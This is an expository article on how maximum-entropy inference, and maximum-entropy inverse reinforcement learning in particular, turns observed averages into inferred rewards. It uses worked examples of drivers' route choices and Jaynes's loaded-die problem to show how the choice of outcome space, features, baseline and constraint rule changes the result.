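# How the choice of features and constraints shapes the rewards inferred by maximum-entropy methods

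## How maximum entropy turns observed averages into a reward

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. Infinitely many probability distributions can match a few known averages, such as the mean number of motorway miles in a driver's trips. The rule selects the most spread-out one. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as a general principle of inference. Since 2008, machine learning researchers have also used it to infer a reward, a numerical score of what someone seems to want, from a record of that person's behaviour. The averages then describe the behaviour, and the numbers that make the model reproduce them are taken as estimates of what the person values. Those numbers depend on how the modeller describes the situation as well as on what the person did.

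### The principle and its exponential form

A probability distribution gives every alternative $x$ on some list a number $p(x)$, none of them negative, with a total of 1. The list is the outcome space. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one alternative is certain and 0.693 (ln 2) for a fair coin. Over $n$ alternatives it peaks at ln $n$, when all are equally likely.

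Claude Shannon derived this formula in 1948 for a theory of communication. Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, as Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. Jaynes's argument for maximizing entropy starts from total ignorance, where equal probabilities are the least prejudiced choice. When some information is available, an inference should use all of it and nothing else. A distribution with less entropy than the information allows favours some alternatives without support from that information.

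Maximum entropy can only use information that is testable. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) calls information testable if there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. A stated average or a bound is testable, but the news that a respected colleague was "very pleased" at some suggestion is not. A testable condition that the distribution must meet is called a constraint.

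Jaynes's example was an impurity atom that can sit at any of a row of sites in a crystal. Past measurements show that a certain cosine of its position averages 0.3, where equal probabilities would give 0. Maximum entropy shifts the probabilities gently towards sites with a high cosine. Because this constraint is weak, the average squared sine falls only from 0.50 under equal probabilities to 0.48. A measured average cosine of 0.95 would have lowered it to 0.09. Jaynes added that nobody should expect estimates from so little information to be very reliable.

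The general solution takes a few lines. Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be features, measurable properties of each alternative, and let $F_k$ be the average that feature $k$ must have. The task is to maximize $H(p)$ while every average comes out right and the probabilities sum to 1. Lagrange's method attaches an unknown number, a multiplier, to each constraint and adds to the entropy the multiplier times the amount by which the constraint fails:

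$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \sum_k w_k\Big(\sum_x p(x)f_k(x) - F_k\Big) + c\Big(\sum_x p(x) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each single $p(x)$ is zero:

$$-\log p(x) - 1 + \sum_k w_k f_k(x) + c = 0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives $e^{c-1}$ times $\exp(\sum_k w_k f_k(x))$. The first factor is the same for every alternative, so all it does is bring the total to 1. Hence

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x)\Big), \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{x'} \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x')\Big).$$

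The multipliers $w_k$ are the weights, and the constraints fix their values. If a weight is zero, the feature's average would have matched the observed value without that constraint. A positive weight shifts probability towards alternatives that have more of the feature.

A short check confirms that this is the maximum, and the only one. Take any other distribution $r$ with the same averages. Since $\log p(x)$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of features, its average is the same under $r$ as under $p$. It follows that

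$$H(p) - H(r) = \sum_x r(x)\log\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, of $r$ from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Relative entropy also gives the more general version of the method. Equal probabilities are sometimes a poor place to start, because some alternatives were likelier than others before any averages came in. The modeller then specifies a baseline distribution $q$ and looks for the distribution that meets the constraints while departing from $q$ as little as possible, in the sense of relative entropy. The same derivation goes through with one extra term, and the answer is

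$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\,q(x)\exp\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x)\Big),$$

where $Z(w)$ now includes $q$ in its sum. With a uniform $q$ this is the plain method again. With any other $q$, the weights measure only the correction that the averages force on the baseline.

### From behaviour to a reward

To apply this to behaviour, researchers describe a task by its states (the possible situations), its actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function scores each state or action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm called the learner infers the reward function from the actions of a demonstrator.

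Learning rewards from demonstrations is attractive because people can often do what they cannot specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the kerb, and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right trade-off.

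However, behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that every demonstration is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Doubling all rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a more troublesome case, in which rewards differ only in states the demonstrator never reached, where a learner could later go badly wrong. Even with exact knowledge of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, the reward is only partly identifiable in a single environment, according to *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) characterizes the remaining ambiguity: changes to the reward where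 the demonstrator never goes, and "shaping" terms whose effects cancel between successive states.

Abbeel and Ng's response was to stop needing the true reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, and defined the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ as the average total of each feature over its behaviour:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],$$

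where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Under that assumption the policy's expected total reward is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are, and if their feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, their rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every weight vector of length 1 or less.

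Their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs about as well as the demonstrator, provided the features can express the true reward. If they miss part of it, the mixture's shortfall relative to the demonstrator can grow in proportion to the largest value of that part.

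Many policies can match the same feature expectations. Suppose three routes have zero, one and two miles of motorway, and a driver's trips average one mile of motorway. The driver could be always taking the second route, tossing a coin between the other two, or taking each route a third of the time. The entropies of these three policies are 0, 0.693 and 1.099 nats.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Jaynes's principle to choose among the candidates, in work that they tested on the routes of taxi drivers. Their method, MaxEnt IRL, treats whole paths as the alternatives. If $f(\zeta)$ is the total of each feature along a path $\zeta$, then

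$$P(\zeta\mid w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\zeta)\big).$$

The exponent $w\cdot f(\zeta)$ serves as the path's total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and adding one unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.718. The formula applies unchanged when every action has a certain result. When results are random, later methods maximize causal entropy, which is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices alone.

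Jaynes's argument shows that the maximum-entropy distribution adds no assumption beyond the constraints, but the distribution can still be wrong. In the three-route case, it gives each route a probability of one third and the motorway a weight of zero, even if the driver took the middle route every day. MaxEnt IRL remains a standard starting point, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it. That paper describes the maximum-entropy distribution as "the most correct" of those that match the demonstrator's averages, which is a stronger claim than Jaynes's argument supports.

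A statistician could reach the same weights without mentioning entropy. Take the exponential formula as given and ask which weights make the demonstrations most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the average feature total in the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood per path is

$$\ell(w) = w\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(w).$$

Differentiating $\log Z(w)$ with respect to $w_k$ brings down a factor $f_k(\zeta)$ in each term of the sum and divides by $Z(w)$, which yields the model's own average of feature $k$. So

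$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \tilde f_k - E_w[f_k].$$

The gradient is the observed feature average minus the expected one. If the model's paths contain too little motorway, the learner raises the motorway weight. It stops when the two averages agree, which is the constraint that maximum entropy imposed. The matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for causal entropy and note that the equivalence requires a reward that is linear in the features. A neural network reward can still be trained by maximum likelihood, but the argument from matched averages no longer justifies this.

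Listing every path is infeasible in a large network because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible end points to compute the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which is all they need to calculate the gradient.

### Two routes, one feature

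In a minimal example, a driver chooses between two routes from home to work. The only feature is "riverside", which is 1 for the route along the river and 0 for the other. The driver takes the river road on 80% of trips. With a uniform baseline, the model gives the river road a probability of $e^w/(e^w+1)$, where $w$ is the feature's weight. Setting this to 0.8 gives $e^w = 4$, so the weight is ln 4, or about 1.386.

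A learner that follows the gradient arrives at the same number:

| Weight | Predicted share of river road | Observed minus expected | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.069 | −0.513 |
| 1.386 | 0.800 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.081 | −0.527 |

The best attainable log-likelihood, −0.500, is minus the entropy of an 80/20 split. At the solution of the plain method, the average log-likelihood always equals minus the entropy.

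### Four choices that precede the data

The driver supplied the 80%. The modeller supplied everything else that went into 1.386, and had to do so before counting a single trip.

The modeller has to choose the outcome space first, because the probabilities are defined over it. Suppose the inland route has two variants, and the modeller lists them separately. The features don't distinguish them, so each gets a probability of 10%. The river road is now eight times as probable as either variant, and its weight rises to ln 8, or 2.079, even though the driver's behaviour hasn't changed. In 1968 Jaynes conceded a related problem, which is that the maximum-entropy answer for continuous quantities changes with the variable used to describe them. He added a principle based on the problem's symmetries to resolve it.

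A baseline distribution can cancel such changes or create new ones. With three listed routes and a baseline of one half for the river road and a quarter for each inland variant, the weight returns to 1.386. With the original two routes and a baseline of two thirds for the river road, the weight falls to ln 2, or 0.693, because the baseline odds are already two to one and the weight only has to double them to match the data. If the baseline gives the river road 80%, the weight is zero.

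The inferred reward also depends on which features the modeller lists. Suppose the river road is also the only one without a toll. Being riverside and being toll-free then always occur together. If the modeller lists both, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so a driver who loves rivers can't be distinguished from one who hates tolls. If the modeller lists only "riverside", that feature gets the full weight of 1.386, whatever the driver's reason was.

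The last choice is the rule that turns data into constraints. Eight river trips out of ten became a required average of exactly 0.8. Because ten trips are a small sample, a more cautious modeller might require only that the average lie within 0.05 of the observed one. The maximum-entropy share of river trips is then 75%, as close to an even split as the rule permits, and the weight drops to ln 3, or 1.099. Ziebart and colleagues cite a general result that allowing slack in the averages amounts to penalizing large weights. The exact rule also fails at the extremes. If the driver had taken the river road on all ten trips, no finite weight would reproduce the average. Any rule that keeps only averages also discards the rest of the record, including the habits of the driver who always took the middle route.

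### Two readings of a weight

Given those choices, 1.386 is the weight that makes the model predict the river road 80% of the time. The weight can be interpreted as a tool for prediction or as a measure of how much the demonstrator, here the driver, likes riverside roads.

The founding papers claim only to match the demonstrator's performance. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's reward function. The Arbital essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's attempts so far. Ziebart and colleagues promise performance equal to the demonstrator's whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are, which leaves those weights unknown. After deriving the multipliers in full, Gleave and Toyer write that one is "(somewhat) justified" in treating them as weights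 of a reward function. Applied work tends to make stronger claims. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the fitted reward as an explicit encoding of the preferences shown in the behaviour.

The difference matters once the situation changes. Suppose the city opens a third road with twice as much riverside, giving it a feature value of 2. With a weight of 1.386, the three roads have relative probabilities of 16, 4 and 1, and the model forecasts that the new road will take 76% of trips. Matching the old average does not support that forecast. The forecast depends on the driver having a stable liking for rivers that grows in proportion to the amount of riverside, and a driver who goes inland whenever it rains has no such liking.

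The second reading holds only if the demonstrator chooses roughly as the formula describes, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of reward. This assumption about how people choose is called the Boltzmann model. The maximum-entropy derivation produced the same formula without assuming anything about psychology, so it is not evidence that drivers behave this way. The computation returns 1.386 whether or not they do. A mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the process that produced the behaviour is called misspecification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that when the behavioural assumption fails, the reward implied by the model is still well defined but need not equal the agent's own.

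Even if the driver is a true Boltzmann chooser, the scale of the reward is ambiguous. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that when there is a single non-negative feature, raising its weight makes the policy closer to optimal, and they call the weight a rationality coefficient. On that view, 1.386 measures how reliably the driver acts on a preference. A driver who consistently follows a weak preference can produce the same 80% as one who erratically follows a strong preference.

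The 80% may combine the choices of several people. If ten drivers share the record, and eight always take the river road while two never do, the pooled weight is still 1.386 but describes none of them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, built a method for such mixed records. They shuffled together 20 unlabelled paths across a small grid, ten from a simulated agent that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rock, and had the learner sort the paths into groups while fitting separate weights to each group.

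## The loaded die and the step from data to constraints

In lectures at the Brandeis Summer School in 1962, Jaynes illustrated the maximum-entropy method with a die. Someone has tossed it a very large number of times, and the average number of spots was 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The task is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Jaynes seems to have meant this as a simple exercise, but it drew decades of criticism. Much of the debate concerns the step that turns the reported average into a constraint on the probabilities.

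### Jaynes's solution

The outcome space is the six faces and the only feature is the number of spots, so the answer has the exponential form

$$p_n = \frac{e^{wn}}{Z(w)}, \qquad n = 1,\dots,6,$$

and only the weight $w$ remains to be found. Put $x = e^w$. An average of 4.5 means that $\sum_n (n-4.5)\,x^n = 0$, and dividing by $x/2$ leaves

$$3x^5 + x^4 - x^3 - 3x^2 - 5x - 7 = 0.$$

This equation has a single positive solution, $x \approx 1.449$, so the weight is about 0.371. Each face is 1.449 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. Scaling the six powers of $x$ so that they sum to 1 gives Jaynes's answer:

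| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05435 | 0.07877 | 0.11416 | 0.16545 | 0.23977 | 0.34749 |

The entropy is 1.614, compared with 1.792 for a fair die. If a demonstrator had chosen the faces, MaxEnt IRL would infer a reward of 0.371 per spot.

### Where the constraint comes from

The figure of 4.5 could be an expected value, which is the sum of each face's spots times its probability, or a sample average, which is calculated from a record of throws. The constraint concerns the expected value, but the problem supplies a sample average. Jaynes acknowledged this gap by saying that the solution holds "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint" (quoted in van Enk, 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*).

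Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that this interpretation is a separate rule. The principle of maximum entropy starts from constraints on distributions, but in practice people have data and need a further rule to turn it into constraints. The usual rule sets expected values equal to observed averages. Uffink investigated several others and showed that the principle gives very different probabilities when they are used.

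Suppose that half the throws were fours and half were fives. The average is 4.5, and Jaynes's answer assigns a probability of 34.7% to a six, even though none was thrown. If the modeller also matches the average of the squared number of spots, which is 20.5, the two constraints together imply that $(n-4)(n-5)$ averages zero, where $n$ is the number of spots. That product is never negative for a whole number, and it is zero only at four and five, so every other face must have probability zero. Both calculations use the same throws and the same principle, and differ only in which averages they match.

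*The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) objects, with some justification, that using only the average of repeated measurements violates Jaynes's own instruction to use all available information, because the measurements also carry information about their variance. But there is no obvious point at which to stop adding constraints. Caticha (2012) points out in *Entropic Inference* that anyone who knows the result of each throw also knows its square, its cube and every other function of it. If a modeller matches the averages of all these functions, the inferred probabilities are just the observed frequencies, and maximizing entropy has contributed nothing.

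Jaynes defended the usual rule with the same likelihood calculation that applies to MaxEnt IRL. Given the exponential form, the weight that makes the data most probable also makes the expected average equal the observed one. Uffink found this justification unsatisfactory. *Entropic Inference* calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong", for two reasons. The first is that the argument needs prior knowledge that this feature is the relevant one. If Jaynes had assumed an exponential form in the square of the number of spots, the same argument would have led him to match the average square instead.

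The second reason is that the argument leaves out what the modeller believed about the weight before seeing the data. If $p(w)$ is that prior distribution and $\tilde f$ the average over $n$ observations, the most probable weight satisfies

$$E_w[f] = \tilde f + \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{d\log p(w)}{dw}.$$

The correction vanishes as $n$ grows. It hardly matters for the very large number of tosses Jaynes specified, but it matters a good deal for ten demonstrations.

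Caticha holds that the method is sound when the modeller knows which expected value is relevant, even if its size has to come from the data. If nothing singles out a feature, the data alone don't provide a constraint. This condition is hard to meet in reward learning, because whoever lists the features must already know what the demonstrator responds to.

### What the learner must have expected

The usual alternative for handling data is Bayesian updating, or conditioning. A learner assigns probabilities in advance to everything it might observe, then keeps only the possibilities consistent with what it learns. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved in 1971 that such an update can produce the maximum-entropy answer, but only if the learner was certain beforehand that the average would be 3.5.

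The proof rests on one fact about conditioning: current beliefs must equal the average of the possible updated beliefs, each weighted by the probability of the news that would produce it. Suppose the learner starts with one sixth on every face and expects to be told the die's average. Suppose also that, whatever average is announced, the updated beliefs will be the maximum-entropy ones. Compare the outer faces, one and six, with the middle faces, three and four. With $x = e^w$ as before,

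$$p_1 + p_6 - p_3 - p_4 = \frac{x(1-x^2)(1-x^3)}{Z(w)}.$$

The two brackets are both positive when $x$ is below 1 and both negative when it is above 1, so the difference is positive for any loaded die. In Jaynes's answer, the outer faces have a total probability of 40.2% and the middle faces 28.0%. At an average of exactly 1 or 6, where the weight is infinite, the difference is 1. But each pair had probability one third before the average was announced, so the difference must average zero over all the announcements the learner might hear. Since the difference is never negative, it must be zero with probability one. Therefore, with probability one, $x = 1$, the weight is zero, and the announced average is 3.5.

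Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the difficulty doesn't depend on starting from equal probabilities. With a baseline distribution $q$, each updated probability is $q_n e^{wn}/Z(w)$. Dividing by $q_n$ removes the baseline from the condition, so the same comparison of faces still works. The learner must then be practically certain that the average will be whatever the baseline already implied. In statistical mechanics, where energy replaces spots, the conclusion is that a system about which nothing is known must be infinitely hot. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, described the problem as "verging on inconsistency" and defended the objection against two early replies.

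The argument's assumptions cannot all hold, and different authors reject different ones. Caticha rejects the uniform starting distribution. For a three-faced die, someone who knows that the average is relevant but not what its value is should give the middle face a probability below one third, because that person already knows something about the die. If the faces are relabelled in a cycle, the same reasoning disfavours a different face, so the choice of the average as the relevant quantity is not neutral.

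Van Enk's calculation keeps the uniform start and gives up maximum entropy. It begins with a learner who regards every possible set of six chances for the die as equally likely, and then conditions on the average of a very long run of throws:

| Face | Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | Bayesian, average 4.5 | Maximum entropy, average 3.5 | Bayesian, average 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
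| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 0.141 |

Uffink had already found that a Bayesian learner who hears an average of 3.5, as in the last column, doesn't return to equal probabilities, even though a fair die would produce that average. Hearing 4.5 makes this learner favour the outer faces over the middle ones, so by the theorem some other announcement must have the opposite effect, and 3.5 does.

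For an average of 4.5, the two methods differ by at most about two percentage points. The Bayesian calculation also gives a standard deviation for each face's probability, and these are large (0.196 for a six). Van Enk therefore thinks it futile to argue over whether 34.7% is more reasonable than 34.2%. Neither Jaynes's solution nor a weight that MaxEnt IRL obtains by exact matching comes with error bars.

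### Long sequences of throws

In 1985, Brian Skyrms offered a way to reconcile the two methods. A single throw has no event corresponding to "the average is 4.5", so the learner needs a larger space of possibilities. Skyrms used sequences of throws, all equally probable. Learning the average rules out every sequence with a different average, and the remaining sequences determine the probability of each face.

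If two throws average 4.5, the possible sequences are 3-6, 4-5, 5-4 and 6-3, so the probability of a six on either throw is 25%. With four throws, 80 sequences have the required total of 18, and 25 of them begin with a six, or 31.3%. As the sequences get longer, the probability of a six approaches Jaynes's 34.7%, because the number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as $e^{NH}$, where $N$ is the length and $H$ the entropy of the frequencies. Among sequences with the right average, those with nearly the maximum-entropy frequencies soon outnumber all the rest.

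Jaynes asked about the next throw, but the 34.7% from this derivation applies to a throw included in the reported average. If all sequences are equally probable, the throws are independent and each is fair, so information about the first thousand doesn't change the one-sixth probability of each face on the next throw.

Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, works out what a learner would have to believe for the method to predict new throws. In one of his models, the order of throws doesn't matter, and the learner's beliefs about the long-run frequencies concentrate around a baseline, with a number $L$ measuring how tightly. If $L$ is much larger than the number of throws $N$, the learner practically discards the data and the prediction stays at the baseline. If both are large and $N$ is much larger than $L$, the prediction is the maximum-entropy one. In that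 case the learner was confident of the baseline and then saw more than enough throws to overturn that confidence. This is a finite version of what Friedman and Shimony found. Porta Mana's second model assumes instead that the average of past throws is all the learner needs from them to predict the next one. For a driver, this would mean that nothing else in the trip record helps.

Yu (2025) gives a two-part defence of Skyrms in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*. The first part is that the theorem may be harmless, because in an infinite space an event with probability one can still fail to happen. Nearly all long sequences of fair throws average close to 3.5, but some average 5, and a learner told that the average is 5 can condition on those. Arthur Hobson made a similar reply in 1972, that a prediction with probability one is the best available on the data but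 may turn out wrong.

The second part addresses critics who remain unhappy. Yu observes that the starting probabilities, the updating rule, and the learner's expectations about future evidence constrain each other, so fixing two of them restricts the third, whatever the rule is. For example, a rule simplified from one of Yu's examples splits all the probability between the two whole numbers on either side of the announced average. Under this rule, face one can gain probability only from averages below 2, so a learner who starts with uniform probabilities must have expected such an average with a probability of at least one in six. If restrictions of this kind are an objection to maximum entropy, they are also an objection to every way of enlarging the space, and Bayesian conditioning would then have no way to handle this kind of news.

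Yu's argument answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is less convincing as a claim that all such restrictions are on a par, because they have different practical effects. After seeing ten throws, a learner who starts with van Enk's spread-out beliefs changes the forecast for the eleventh, while one who regards all sequences as equally probable does not. Someone who collects demonstrations to learn what a driver likes is presumably more like the first learner.

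### Slack and regularization

The driver who took the river road on eight trips out of ten is a useful test of the constraint rule by itself, because the problem has only two routes. Once the river road's share is fixed, so is the whole distribution, and maximizing entropy has no further effect. The Friedman-Shimony theorem doesn't apply either, because a learner can be quite unsure about the share and still give each road one half. A third road with twice as much riverside would turn the problem into the three-sided die, where the theorem does apply.

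Exact matching gave a weight of ln 4, or 1.386. If the driver's long-run share were 0.8, the share in ten trips would typically differ from it by about 0.13. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) makes the general point that a measured constraint is only as precise as the sample size allows, and that the classic method has no obvious way to account for this. Jaynes knew of the problem, and ignoring it was the first of three approaches he offered.

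As before, a more cautious modeller can let the average miss by some tolerance $\beta$:

$$\text{maximize } H(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|E_p[f]-\tilde f\,\big| \le \beta.$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the river road's share is 0.7 and the weight becomes ln(7/3), or 0.847. The inferred preference for rivers falls by almost two fifths, even though the data are the same ten trips.

Most machine learning researchers would get the same result by regularization, which means subtracting a penalty for large weights from the average log-likelihood $\ell(w)$. The learner then maximizes

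$$\ell(w) - \beta|w|.$$

For a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives $\tilde f - E_w[f] = \beta$, so the learner stops raising the weight when the expected share is still $\beta$ below the observed share. This is the edge of the tolerance band, so the penalty's coefficient equals the tolerance. If the observed share is within $\beta$ of the baseline's prediction, the weight is exactly zero.

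A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}w^2$, gives $\tilde f - E_w[f] = \alpha w$, so features with larger weights get more slack. The formula from *Entropic Inference* gives the same condition, with $\alpha = 1/(n\sigma^2)$, when the prior on the weight is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. With ten trips and a standard deviation of 0.92, the weight is again 0.847. If the driver keeps to 80% over 100 trips, the weight rises to 1.29, and over 1,000 trips to 1.38. A fixed tolerance of 0.1 would hold the weight at 0.847 however many trips the driver made, so a modeller who uses a tolerance should shrink it as the data accumulate.

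Engineers usually choose a penalty because it improves predictions on new data. That is a good reason when the goal is prediction, but a weaker one when the weights are meant to measure what someone values, because slack can change the features' relative weights. Suppose a driver has four routes, one for each combination of riverside or inland and with or without shops. The driver takes riverside routes on 80% of trips and passes shops on 60%, independently. Exact matching gives weights of 1.386 for the river and 0.405 for shops, so the driver appears to like rivers about three and a half times as much as shops. With a tolerance of 0.1, the river weight falls to 0.847 and the shop weight to zero, so the driver appears not to care about shops.

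The choice matters even more when all the demonstrations agree. If all ten trips had followed the river, exact matching would fail, and a tolerance of 0.1 would give a weight of ln 9, or 2.197. A tolerance of 0.05 would give 2.944, and 0.01 would give 4.595. The trips show only that the weight is positive and large. The tolerance determines its actual size, as it does for a penalty on any feature that never appears in the demonstrations.

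## The same die with finer outcomes

Jaynes solved the die problem over six outcomes, one for each face. Teddy Seidenfeld sorted the throws into fourteen outcomes instead. Under the same constraint, maximum entropy then gave the faces different probabilities from those Jaynes found.

### Fourteen outcomes

A person looking at a die on a table sees the top face and one or two side faces. Seidenfeld sorted throws by the number on top and by whether the visible side faces add up to less than, equal to or more than that number. Of the eighteen combinations, four cannot occur on a standard die, whose opposite faces add up to seven. When a 1 is on top, every side face is larger, so only one outcome is possible. When a 2 is on top, the visible side faces can total 1 or more than 2, but never exactly 2. A 3 on top allows all three outcomes, because the 1 and the 2 can be visible together. The first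 row of the table gives the remaining counts, and the other two rows give the maximum-entropy probabilities when the average number of spots is 55/14, or about 3.93.

| Top face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability, six outcomes | 0.11122 | 0.12908 | 0.14981 | 0.17387 | 0.20180 | 0.23422 |
| Probability, fourteen outcomes | 0.07143 | 0.14286 | 0.21429 | 0.14286 | 0.21429 | 0.21429 |

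Fourteen equally likely outcomes would produce Seidenfeld's average. With fourteen outcomes, the constraint therefore has no effect, its weight is zero, and each face's probability is proportional to its number of outcomes. Six equally likely faces average only 3.5, so the six-outcome calculation needs a weight of 0.149 per spot to reach Seidenfeld's average.

The same thing happens at other averages. Let $c_n$ be the number of outcomes with face $n$ on top. The constraint doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so they share the face's probability $p_n$ equally. The entropy over the fourteen outcomes is then

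$$H_{14} = H_6 + \sum_n p_n \log c_n,$$

where $H_6$ is the entropy over the faces. Maximizing this sum instead of $H_6$ gives

$$p_n = \frac{c_n\,e^{wn}}{Z(w)}.$$

Splitting a face into $c_n$ outcomes thus has the same effect as adding $\log c_n$ to its reward, which is 1.099 for three outcomes. For Jaynes's average of 4.5, the weight falls from 0.371 to 0.245. The probability of a 6 falls only from 34.7% to 33.1%, but a 3 is now more probable than a 4.

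If a demonstrator had chosen the faces, the choice of outcomes could change even the direction of the inferred preference. With six outcomes, an average of 3.7 gives a weight of 0.069, and a learner would conclude that the demonstrator likes spots. With fourteen, the same average gives a weight of −0.091, and the learner would conclude that the demonstrator dislikes them.

Splitting every outcome into the same number of parts leaves the faces' probabilities and the weight unchanged. For example, a die with a given face on top can sit in four positions, so listing all 24 positions changes neither. Adding an unrelated coin toss also changes neither, because it doubles the number of outcomes for every face. Seidenfeld's sorting, however, splits the faces into different numbers of outcomes. Someone walking around the die sees eight different views, four of a single side face and four of a pair.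 When a 1 is on top, all eight views belong to one outcome, but when a 3 is on top, they divide into three outcomes with two, one and five views.

### How much any rule can conclude

This problem is an instance of representation dependence, in which two descriptions of the same situation lead to different answers. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (Halpern and Koller, 2004) gives two examples that require only counting.

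In the first example, we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only property in the language, there are two possibilities, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the language has the properties red, blue and green, and "colourful" means having at least one of them. Seven of the eight possible combinations are colourful, so the probability is 7/8.

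The second example assumes that half of all birds fly. The properties "bird" and "flies" give four combinations. Equal probabilities satisfy the constraint, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. The properties "bird" and "flying bird" give only three combinations, since every flying bird is a bird. Equal probabilities again satisfy the constraint, but the probability that something is a bird is now 2/3.

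Halpern and Koller showed that this difficulty is much more general, though critics have often used such examples against maximum entropy in particular. In their framework, an inference procedure starts with all the distributions that meet the constraints, keeps some or all of them, and concludes whatever is true of every one it keeps. Maximum entropy keeps only the distribution with the highest entropy, while logical entailment keeps them all and so concludes only what the constraints guarantee. A procedure is "essentially entailment" if, whenever it concludes that a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the constraints already guarantee that the probability lies between them or equals one of them, so the procedure can only rule out the end points.

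Suppose a modeller adds a constraint that links the existing alternatives to some new ones without ruling out any distribution over the existing ones, such as a definition of "colourful" as "red, blue or green". A procedure is robust if such additions never change its conclusions about the original alternatives. In their first theorem, Halpern and Koller proved that every robust procedure is essentially entailment, given mild assumptions about which constraints the procedure accepts.

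Representation independence is a weaker requirement. A translation maps every event in one description to an event in another and preserves "or" and "not". It is faithful if one event implies another after translation exactly when it did before, so it cannot add information by, for instance, making a possible event impossible. A procedure is representation independent if, under every faithful translation, the translated constraints lead to the original conclusions translated in the same way.

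Two theorems show what this still rules out. If the constraints only state that some event is certain, a representation-independent procedure does essentially no more than logical entailment. It can conclude only that another event is certain, that it is impossible, or that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Such a procedure also cannot assume independence by default. If someone describes a die and mentions the weather but gives no information about the weather, maximum entropy treats the two as independent, while a representation-independent procedure cannot always do so.

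The colours show why. Suppose that, without any information, a procedure gives "colourful" a probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. "Colourful" could be translated as "red", so red must also have probability $\alpha$, as must blue and green. But "colourful" could also be translated as "red, blue or green". If the colours exclude one another, that event has probability $3\alpha$, which cannot equal $\alpha$ as required.

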